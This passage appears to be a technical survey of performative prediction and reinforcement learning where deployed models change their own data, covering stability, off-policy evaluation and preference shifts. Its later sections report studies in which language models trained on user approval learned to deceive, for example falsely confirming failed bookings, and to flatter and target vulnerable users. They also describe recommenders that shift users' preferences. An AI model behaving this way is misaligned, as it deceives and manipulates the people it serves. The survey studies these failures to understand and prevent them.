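At the general rate for convex losses, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes on the order of a million deployments, far more than most organisations could manage. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a model with $d$ parameters and a gap of $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants, a model with 10 parameters needs about 70 deployments to reach 0.001. They also prove that the number can hardly be reduced further when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d$. The advantage is limited to small models, since a model with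 a million parameters would need about seven million deployments by the same formula. If $\rho$ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

The result for mixtures extends to environments that depend on the whole history of deployed models. Stability then means only that no fixed model would have done better on the data that arose. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the environment, but it can hold even when results are very poor. In the original RoboToy, the robot that runs every day has no external regret, so it meets this standard while ruining its motors.

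### Local and global stability

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that mixtures work less well for policies than for prediction rules. A different prediction rule can be tested on the same data, but a different policy visits different states, and how often it visits them depends on transition probabilities that change between deployments.

Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no fixed policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produced. It is locally stable if no slight shift towards another policy would have helped. Both definitions use a weighted sum, over states, of how much better or worse the other policy's actions would be. The global definition weights each state by how often the other policy would visit it, while the local one weights it by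 how often the deployed policy does.

Local stability needs no assumption about the environment. Mandal's algorithm keeps a separate set of action probabilities for each state and raises the probability of actions with higher estimated value, adjusting more in states the policy visits often. After $T$ deployments with $A$ actions, the gap from local stability is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}}$$

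With 10 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it takes about 70,000 deployments to bring this bound down to 1, a tenth of the highest possible return. When the algorithm has to estimate values from samples, it also needs to be able to start trials from any state and action. A simulator allows that, but a health service can't put a patient into a chosen condition.

Global stability can be impossible. In Mandal's counterexample, the survival chain, an agent must pass several stages in a row and receives reward only if it passes them all. At each stage it takes action 1 or action 2. Under one set of rules, action 1 is always safe and action 2 ends the attempt with a certain probability, say one half. Under the other set, the actions are reversed. Whatever policy the agent deploys, the rules that hold are those under which it is less likely to succeed. (Mandal used the language model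 Fable 5 to construct this example.)

Suppose the agent's policies choose almost evenly between the actions, half of them leaning slightly towards action 1 and half towards action 2. Each set of rules then holds half the time. At any single stage, either action is safe with an average probability of 0.75, so a small change gains almost nothing. The mixture can come as close to local stability as one likes. But always taking action 1 would succeed for certain whenever the first set of rules held:

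| Stages | Chance of success, nearly even mixture | Chance of success in the same environments, always action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.500 |

Other mixtures have the same problem. No policy has more than a 0.056 probability of passing ten stages under the rules it produces. Tossing a coin once to choose between "always 1" and "always 2" would succeed half the time under either set of rules. For any given mixture, at least one of these two policies must therefore do better on average. With a single stage, the difference disappears because the chance of success is then a simple average over actions.

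To obtain global stability, Mandal limits how far the transition probabilities can move. Under every policy, they must stay within a distance $\epsilon_P$ of some fixed reference. They may still jump within this range, and the rewards may respond in any way. A variant of the algorithm, which adjusts equally in all states, then approaches global stability up to an error of

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

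Running the algorithm longer does not lower this error floor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\epsilon_P=0.01$, the floor is 9, while the highest possible return is 10.

Mandal argues that some floor is unavoidable and proves a lower bound of $\gamma\epsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$, or about 0.011 with the same numbers. But the proof covers only learners with limited data, fewer than about 8,300 trials in a problem with 20 actions. The two-stage survival chain gives a floor that remains no matter how much data the learner has, though it is proportional to $\epsilon_P^2$ and is only about 0.00005. The true floor could therefore be far below 9.

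### What a stable policy is worth

The survival chain also shows that global stability can be the wrong goal. If the agent switched to always taking action 1, the second set of rules would apply, and it would almost never pass ten stages. Tossing a coin at every stage gives it the best chance of success that any policy can achieve in the environment that policy produces. The agent in the chain behaves almost optimally without being globally stable, while the running robot is stable but earns much less reward than it could.

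A practical advantage of stability is that one can test for it without knowing how the environment would respond to any other model or policy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the test for prediction in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023): one collects data under the current model, trains the best model for those data, and checks whether it does better than the current one on those data. The test is harder for a policy because the data come only from the states it visits and the actions it takes. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the deployed policy sometimes takes the actions a better policy would take.

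A stable policy also ends the cycle of retraining, which saves money and makes the system more predictable for its users. It may also be nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the environment responds weakly enough relative to how sharply the loss penalises a poor fit.

Convergence alone doesn't show that the model's influence on the data is weak enough for retraining to find a good model. In one case of Miller and colleagues' counterexample, the model is a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the data are $z=0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z+\theta^2/2$. A learner that takes $z$ as given chooses $\theta=z$, so each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, and the model converges to 0. The loss after deployment is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at 0. Retraining that starts from a best model therefore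 moves steadily toward the worst one, even though each step lowers the loss on the latest data.

Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear only what confirms their views. More data from a stable policy can't reveal a policy that would perform better by changing the environment. Stability is therefore most useful where other evidence shows that a system has little influence on its environment.

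## Can past data show what a new policy will do to its environment?

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered by one policy to estimate how well a new policy will do before it is deployed. In a stationary environment, this only requires estimating the reward the new policy would have received in the past. If the environment responds to the agent, it also requires estimating how the environment would have changed under the new policy.

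Suppose the robot in RoboToy has run every day for 100 days. Brief test walks, too short to cause wear, have recorded what walking would have earned each day. Walking now earns about 2.93, down from 8. A trend fitted to these records falls by 1% a day, so it predicts that walking will earn about 1.07 after another 100 days. But if the robot walks from now on, its motors will stop wearing out and walking will still earn about 2.93.

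This error leads to the wrong decision. Over the next 100 days, the trend predicts a total return of 186 for walking and 232 for running, so the operator would keep the robot running, even though the total return from walking would be 293. The records are accurate, but they show how the return from walking declines when the robot runs, and the operator needs to know how that return changes when the robot walks.

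### Reweighting the past

Chandak and colleagues developed an algorithm for this problem called OPEN. It first estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode, using a standard technique called importance sampling. If the old policy $\beta$ chose action $A_j$ after observation $O_j$ at step $j$, and the new policy is $\pi$, the estimate for episode $i$ is

$$\hat J_i(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(A_j|O_j)}{\beta(A_j|O_j)}\Bigr)R_t$$

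Rewards get more weight if they followed actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. For example, suppose that each day the old policy runs with probability 0.8 and walks with probability 0.2, while the new policy always walks. The ratio is $1/0.2=5$ on walking days and 0 on running days. With unworn motors, the estimate is 40 on a walking day and 0 on a running day. The average is 8, which is correct, although each day's estimate is far off.

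These estimates describe the new policy in the environment that the old policy left behind, so they still contain the wrong trend. OPEN therefore applies a second correction. Let $\rho_i$ be the product of all the ratios in episode $i$. Chandak and colleagues prove that, under assumptions discussed below, multiplying the next episode's estimate by $\rho_i$ gives the right answer on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid J_i(\pi)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_\beta\bigl[\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid M_i\bigr]$$

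Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the new policy's true performance in episode $i$, and $M_i$ is the environment in that episode. In the example, walking earns 8 today. Tomorrow it will earn 8 if the robot walks today and 7.92 if it runs. If the robot follows the old policy today, walking will earn 7.936 on average tomorrow, a decline of 0.8%. The second correction gives weight 5 to days that follow a walk and weight 0 to days that follow a run, so the average becomes $0.2\times5\times8=8$. This removes the decline, which is correct for a robot that always walks. The second correction is unnecessary if the change is known to be passive.

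### Fitting the trend through the noise

OPEN next has to work out how the new policy's performance changes from one episode to the next. In the simplest case, $J_{i+1}=\theta J_i$, where $\theta=1$ means no change and $\theta=0.99$ means a loss of 1% per episode. The obvious way to estimate $\theta$ is least squares, which picks the value that best predicts each episode's performance from the one before.

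Noise in the values being predicted is harmless on average, but noise in the inputs biases the slope towards zero. Ignoring wear for a moment, suppose walking always earns 8, so the true $\theta$ is 1. The estimates are 40 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 256. Regressing each day's estimate on the previous day's gives

$$\theta=\frac{8^2}{8^2+256}=0.2$$

which would mean that the robot loses 80% of its performance every day. More data doesn't help, because the noise in the inputs doesn't average out.

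(Chandak and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the regression with the second correction, treating the errors in input and target as uncorrelated. But both contain the ratio $\rho_i$, so their errors are related and the bias may be different. In this example it happens to vanish.)

The remedy is an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with the error in it. OPEN uses an earlier estimate. Yesterday's estimate says something about today's performance, because performance usually changes gradually, and Chandak and colleagues prove that it is uncorrelated with the error in today's estimate. In the simplest version, the resulting slope is

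$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}}{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\hat J_i}$$

In the example, the terms in the numerator and denominator both average 64, so the slope is 1. But the estimate has high variance, because the terms in the numerator are zero unless the robot walks three days in a row, which happens with probability 0.008, or about four times in 500 days.

To reduce the variance, the full algorithm weights the squared errors of the regression instead of the values, and scales the weights to add up to one. It also predicts each performance from many past values and uses a steadier instrument, which includes the old policy's observed return. It then applies the fitted rule repeatedly to predict performance in the next episode, then the one after that. The proof that the slope converges to the right value covers linear rules with one past value, while the experiments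 used 400.

### What OPEN assumes

OPEN assumes, without modeling the motors, that a policy's performance changes according to a fixed rule. Under this rule, that policy's current performance and the policy in use are enough to determine the probabilities of how well it will perform in the next episode. Chandak and colleagues call this assumption higher-order stationarity because the rule stays fixed even as performance changes.

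RoboToy satisfies the assumption. If walking earns $x$ today, then tomorrow it will earn $x$ if the robot walks today and $0.99x$ if it runs today, whatever happened before. The assumption fails for a motor that deteriorates without any effect on performance until it breaks. A motor about to fail and a new one have the same record of returns, so no method that uses only returns can tell them apart. Performance that rises and falls in a regular cycle is an intermediate case. Its current value doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, but the last two values do, which is why OPEN can use several values.

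A second assumption is that the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one would take. The second correction covers only the latest episode's influence on the environment. If behaviour in earlier episodes also directly affects the next environment, each of those episodes needs its own ratio, which raises the variance further.

### The experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated problems. In each, they logged 2,000 episodes under one policy and predicted another policy's average return over the next 200 episodes. They repeated this 30 times for every method and every rate of change.

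| Problem | What changes | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| RoboToy | Running wears out the motors | Active |
| Mountain car | The engine weakens in proportion to the car's average speed | Active |
| Diabetes treatment | The patient's response to insulin and glucose goes back and forth between two settings | Passive |
| Air-ambulance dispatch | Urgent calls become more and less frequent, and each ambulance slows down with use | Hybrid |

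The experiments compared OPEN with importance sampling, over either the whole log or the latest 400 episodes, and with Prognosticator, an earlier method that fits a curve to past performance and assumes passive change. Importance sampling over the whole log worked well when nothing changed, but its bias grew with the rate of change. Prognosticator followed the trends better, and OPEN generally predicted more accurately than either. In one RoboToy run, the old policy mostly walked and the new one mostly ran. The new policy's estimated performance fell slowly in the log, and OPEN correctly predicted that it would fall faster after deployment.

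OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes problem, where the second correction has nothing to correct. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's curves, which miss the trend if they are too simple and extrapolate badly if they are too flexible. Better forecasting may therefore also explain some of OPEN's advantage on the other problems. The comparison doesn't include a version of OPEN without the second correction, so it doesn't settle this.

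When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied so much between trials that its mean squared error was high despite its low bias. The test conditions were also favourable, because in every problem except RoboToy the old policy was an even mixture of the new policy and random choice, which keeps each ratio below 2. Even then, the product of the ratios over the 30 decisions in a mountain-car episode could in principle approach $2^{30}$, about a billion. OPEN gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues warn that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible".

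### What the log has to contain

If the old policy always chose running, the ratio for walking has a zero in the denominator, so OPEN cannot be used. No other method could predict walking's future return without further assumptions. The test walks show that the return from walking declines by 1% a day, but not whether running, rust or some combination is responsible. If walking neither repairs the motors nor wears them out faster than running does, its return after another 100 days could be anything from 1.07 to 2.93.

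*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a similar result for predictions that can influence outcomes. If a deployed model always makes the same prediction for the same features, data gathered under it cannot identify the prediction's effect. Suppose a model predicts $\hat y=2x$ for a person with feature $x$, and the outcome is $3x$. The outcome may be $3x$ regardless of the prediction, or it may be $x+\hat y$. Both explanations fit the data, but if a new model predicts $\hat y=x$, the first implies an outcome of $3x$ and the second implies $2x$.

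They describe three ways out, all of which require a record of the predictions:

- **Random variation.** If the model sometimes gives different predictions to people with the same features, comparing their outcomes reveals the effect.
- **A model more complex than the world.** If the old model had predicted $2x+x^2$, any effect of the prediction would put a curve in the outcomes. This works only if the direct effect of $x$ is known to be simpler, for instance a straight line.
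- **A cutoff.** In the earlier example of schools that help students below a cutoff, those just above and just below it are nearly alike except for the help. Without further assumptions, the comparison is informative only near the cutoff.

The more a new model differs from the old one, the more the conclusions depend on such assumptions, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend small updates.

Control engineers face the same problem when they study a machine while a controller is running it. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a simple example in which the data are not enough to distinguish a parameter of the machine from a parameter of the controller. The usual solution is to add a small probing signal to the controller's commands. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that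 no probing signal is necessary if the controller is complex enough, or acts with enough delay, relative to the machine. This resembles the second way out above.

### Experiments that separate the causes

The most direct experiment is to choose at random whether the robot runs or walks in each block of days, and to measure the return from walking before and after each block. The change is passive if the return falls by the same amount after both kinds of block, active if it falls only after running, and hybrid if it falls after both but more after running. Ten-day blocks make the effect easier to see than single days, since ten days of running lower the return by 9.6%. Random timing matters because if the robot walked only in dry weather, when motors rust less, running would look more harmful than it is.

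Comparing two groups of machines would be quicker, but Störck and colleagues consider it highly unrealistic in industry to assume that several environments change in the same way. Websites have millions of users, whom they can assign to different policies. Even then, the data must include the kind of variation the new policy will introduce. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) studies online advertisers bidding to show adverts to people who tire of them. The researchers wanted to adjust the bid as each person saw more adverts, but their data came from an experiment that gave each person one fixed adjustment throughout. They could use the data to evaluate only policies with fixed adjustments, so they used one of these as an approximation and tested the policy they wanted on live traffic.

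*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) attempts to choose the randomness in advance so that later evaluation will be accurate. However, it assumes that users and rewards don't depend on earlier recommendations.

If the agent can observe what it might be changing, statistical tests can check directly whether its actions have an effect. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) presents a method that tests whether actions affect how the state changes, and that can skip variables already known to be beyond the agent's control. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method that learns to split the state into a part that actions can influence and a part they cannot. Neither method directly helps when the agent cannot observe what it is changing, such as a robot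 that cannot sense the wear on its motor.

### Later methods

Few later methods evaluate policies from logs under active change. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) cites OPEN but models rewards as depending on the date rather than on past actions. Its method relies mainly on past data that share a feature with the target date, so a forecast for a Saturday draws mainly on earlier Saturdays. On a month of data from the video app Kuaishou, it learned policies with higher estimated returns in the following month than earlier methods did. Because it doesn't model the effects of past actions, it would predict the same future for the robot's motors whether the robot walked or ran.

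*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) provides the confidence intervals that OPEN lacks. It uses old data to predict rewards and a small amount of new data to correct the predictions. However, the rewards change between known periods, and the agent does not cause the changes. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on choosing adverts, assumes that the same advert shown to the same kind of user has the same reward distribution under every policy, which rules out fatigue. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows hybrid change, but its learner discovers the change by deploying successive models.

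The main alternative is to model the environment and simulate the new policy in it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a network on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. The training data came from 7,500 simulated users and a mixture of policies. The method requires a model of how preferences lead to choices, though it still worked when that model was somewhat wrong.

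In their results, such a model ranked two recommenders correctly but missed almost all of the difference in engagement between them. One recommender maximised long-term engagement, and the other did the same but was penalised for shifting users' preferences. True engagement was 7.49 for the first and 5.28 for the second, while the learned model's estimates were 5.58 and 5.42. The estimate for the first may have been too low because that recommender moved users to preferences that were rare in the data.

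*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports evidence from real users. Its simulator, trained on data from an old policy, predicted users' choices about as accurately after a new policy was launched (0.760) as on its training data (0.763). The researchers expect the simulator to stay accurate if the logs are varied and the new policy is not radically different. The result does not show that it could predict lasting changes in users' tastes.

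### Benchmarks

There seems to be no standard benchmark for active change. When Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, released a toolkit for changing environments, they noted that earlier researchers had each built their own tests. NS-Gym adds change to familiar problems such as balancing a pole, and lets the user decide when a parameter changes, how it changes and what the agent is told. But the parameters follow

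$$\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,t)$$

which has no place for the agent's actions, so all the change is passive. Run and Ding recommend NS-Gym for testing the agents they survey, and leave out change caused by other learning agents.

The closest thing to a benchmark is the published code for Chandak and colleagues' problems. A more demanding test would pair environments whose logs show the same average trend for different reasons. In RoboToy, if the robot runs on 80% of days, chosen at random, its walking performance falls by about 0.8% a day. In a passive twin of RoboToy, it would fall by 0.8% a day whatever the robot did. A good method should predict that a robot that always walks will maintain its performance in RoboToy but keep getting worse in the twin.

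## Should an agent be rewarded for the changes it causes?

A recommender system that can predict how its suggestions change people's tastes can use those predictions to avoid boring them, but also to steer them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards either use if it raises the return. A robot that wears out its motors lowers its own return, but a recommender raises its return when it changes users in ways that make them click more, even if they would have objected to the change beforehand.

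### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results either by doing a task better or by making the task easier. They built two small tests in which learners are meant to improve only by doing the task better.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected squared error at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no randomness at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next error, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

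The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the present round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect. Defecting passes the test because cooperation stands for investing in one's own future inputs.

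Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Changing future inputs can improve only future results, and these algorithms adjusted the learner using only present results, so the incentive to make such changes existed but was hidden from the learner.

The incentive to cooperate came back when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still had the same reward and a discount factor of zero. But a learner that happened to keep cooperating earned 0, while one that kept defecting earned −0.5, so the outer loop copied the cooperator. Large populations and frequent replacement made failure more likely.

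Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, again with a discount factor of zero. An agent that seldom changes its behaviour mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperation can look as good as defection.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The next learner to arrive then gets the benefit of a cooperator's action, and the cooperator may itself move to a copy where the last learner defected. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

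Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, a news recommender that learns to predict clicks. The simulated users are programmed to become more interested in any topic the recommender shows them, and to use the service more when they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. The additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems can look safe because they aren't yet good enough to exploit the incentive.

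### What a recommender does to preferences

Carroll and colleagues, whose learned model of recommender users appeared in the previous section, proposed measuring how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it, and training it to avoid those changes. They represent each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users start near 130 degrees but choose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can gain engagement by shifting their preferences toward those directions.

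To detect this, Carroll and colleagues calculate the value of the content users choose under three sets of preferences: those users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had picked content at random. The random recommender is a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system in the table maximises the sum of the three values.

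| Content valued by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but the content users chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

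The penalised system was trained to maximise the total, so its high score is expected. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the unpenalised long-term system's and slightly lower than the short-sighted system's, which a company that earns money from engagement might not accept. The penalty also worked when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on a learned model of the users, raising the total from 3.36 to 15.52. But they designed the simulation to reward shifting preferences, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real feeds.

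### Whose preferences should count?

Comparing a user's initial and current preferences doesn't settle which a system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a dynamic-reward MDP, which adds a variable $\theta$ for the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's actions can change $\theta$ through the transition probabilities $p(s',\theta'|s,\theta,a)$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s,a,s')$.

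This resembles the task variable $z$, except that a person, unlike a motor, can have opinions about their own condition. They can judge the same event differently before, during and after a change, so each step has several possible rewards.

One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. In a version with invented numbers, an assistant can encourage him or leave him alone in each of three years. If it encourages him, he spends the year writing poetry and dislikes it. Otherwise, he writes nothing and his ambition returns. He values a year of poetry at 10 when he is ambitious and at −10 when he is unhappy, and a year without poetry at 0 in either state.

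| Plan | By initial preferences | By current preferences | By final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage him every year | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each standard leads to a different plan. If the assistant judges by his initial preferences, it keeps him in poetry for good, because nothing he learns about the life can count against it. If it judges by his final preferences, it makes him miserable for two years and then lets his old ambition return, so that he looks back with approval. If it judges by his current preferences, it leaves him alone, which seems the best choice here.

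Using current preferences leads to a worse result in another of their examples, in which a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. After seeing one, he values being left alone at −100 and seeing further theories at 100. Over two steps, showing him theories earns $-100+100=0$ and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises final preferences would do so even if it planned only one step ahead.

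Rewarding the system according to Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the system will keep him believing and pull him back if he begins to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on fresh preferences may not help, since Bob would still ask for conspiracy theories.

We also cannot choose between the standards by finding a better formula that uses only the rewards and transitions. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes being nudged when she is tired but is glad of it once she is energised. They give this example the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but any rule based only on rewards and transitions must treat the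 two cases alike.

Adding $\theta$ to the state makes the transition rules stationary, as it did for motor wear, but does not answer this question. The natural formulation of the enlarged problem rewards each step according to the preferences held at that step. This adopts one of the standards without justification, and that standard gives the wrong result for Bob. Many recommender systems adopt the same standard when they maximise total engagement, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to judging by final preferences.

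### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from ratings by its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters and existing safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, Williams and colleagues trained the model on this feedback and collected new conversations with the updated version. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four settings:

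- **Therapy.** Some users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, and the model learned to give it.
- **Bookings.** A booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks and made them much more likely to do it.
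- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when Williams and colleagues removed that clue.

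The advice setting was the only one of the four in which the model earned a higher reward by changing what the user did next, and Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. In therapy and politics, each conversation had a single reply, and the model earned approval by telling people what they already wanted to hear. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that training on approval leads models to exploit users' existing weaknesses than that it leads them to create new ones. Williams and colleagues also tried planning over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

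Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed much of the harm. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety data improved scores without making the therapy model less harmful.

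### Deployed assistants

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare versions on live traffic, and OpenAI released it.

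An assistant can also raise its ratings in ways other than flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial in which each of three versions of an assistant received at least a million prompts. The more weight training gave to predicted "Love" reactions, the more of these reactions users left. The version trained with the greatest weight on these predictions also began ending conversations unnecessarily.

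*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, using an automated, privacy-preserving tool. The study looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, substitute the assistant's moral judgement for the user's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, so even that rate could affect many of them.

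In separate data from users who had left feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A preference model, which predicts human ratings for use as a training reward, also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues note that users' high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant rather than a failure to see the harm. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that people may also rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.

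Some users had clearly acted on what the assistant told them. Those who sent personal messages it had drafted often regretted sending them and said the words weren't their own. Most of those who had adopted a conspiracy theory with its encouragement still believed it. Ratings collected afterwards would therefore show the harm from the messages but could make encouraging a conspiracy theory look like a success, as in Bob's case.

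This evidence is observational, so it doesn't show that training on ratings caused the conversations, or that users would have believed something different without the assistant. The share of worrying conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave feedback may also have changed. The GPT-4o update is better evidence about cause, because OpenAI attributes the flattery to the change in training. But OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could see whether it had a lasting effect on users.

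### Shorter horizons

The simplest proposal is to keep systems short-sighted. An agent can't learn to cause a change that takes longer than its planning horizon, and even a faster change may not bring enough reward within a short horizon to be worth causing. Carroll and colleagues study problems with two possible reward functions and a permanent switch from one to the other. They prove that if the average reward available after the switch exceeds the best available without it, a system that maximises reward, judged at each moment by the preferences held at that moment, will cause the switch once its horizon is long enough.

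But a short horizon also leaves out the later harm an agent's influence can do. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes users' trust in the service over time, so a system with a one-step horizon chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI likewise promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that users come to resent, but it could reward flattery that makes them want more of it.

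Short-sightedness is also hard to guarantee, as the population-based training experiments showed. A company that tries several versions of a system for a few weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement is in effect running its own outer loop, even if each version is short-sighted. Williams and colleagues' therapy model learned to exploit vulnerable users even though each training conversation had only a single reply.

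### Penalties against a baseline

Penalties such as the one Carroll and colleagues propose require a baseline, a description of how people would have changed without the system. Changes under a feed of random content are an imperfect baseline, because nobody uses such a feed. The baseline changes may also be no better for people than those the system causes. If people would have drifted towards conspiracy theories anyway, a penalty for departing from the baseline discourages a recommender from helping them.

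The result also depends on how a system uses the baseline. One rule is to judge every outcome by the preferences people would have had without the system. This rule fails the would-be poet. He would have remained ambitious if left alone, so the assistant again pushes him into poetry. A stricter rule forbids any departure from the baseline, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing.

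*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a compromise that lets people and systems influence each other but limits how far a system may shift preferences, both in a single step and in total over a given period. However, these limits don't distinguish good changes from bad, since a student who loses a prejudice may move as far as one who acquires it.

### Ignoring chosen effects

Another approach lets a system influence people but does not reward it for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, which contains things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, such as a person's political beliefs.

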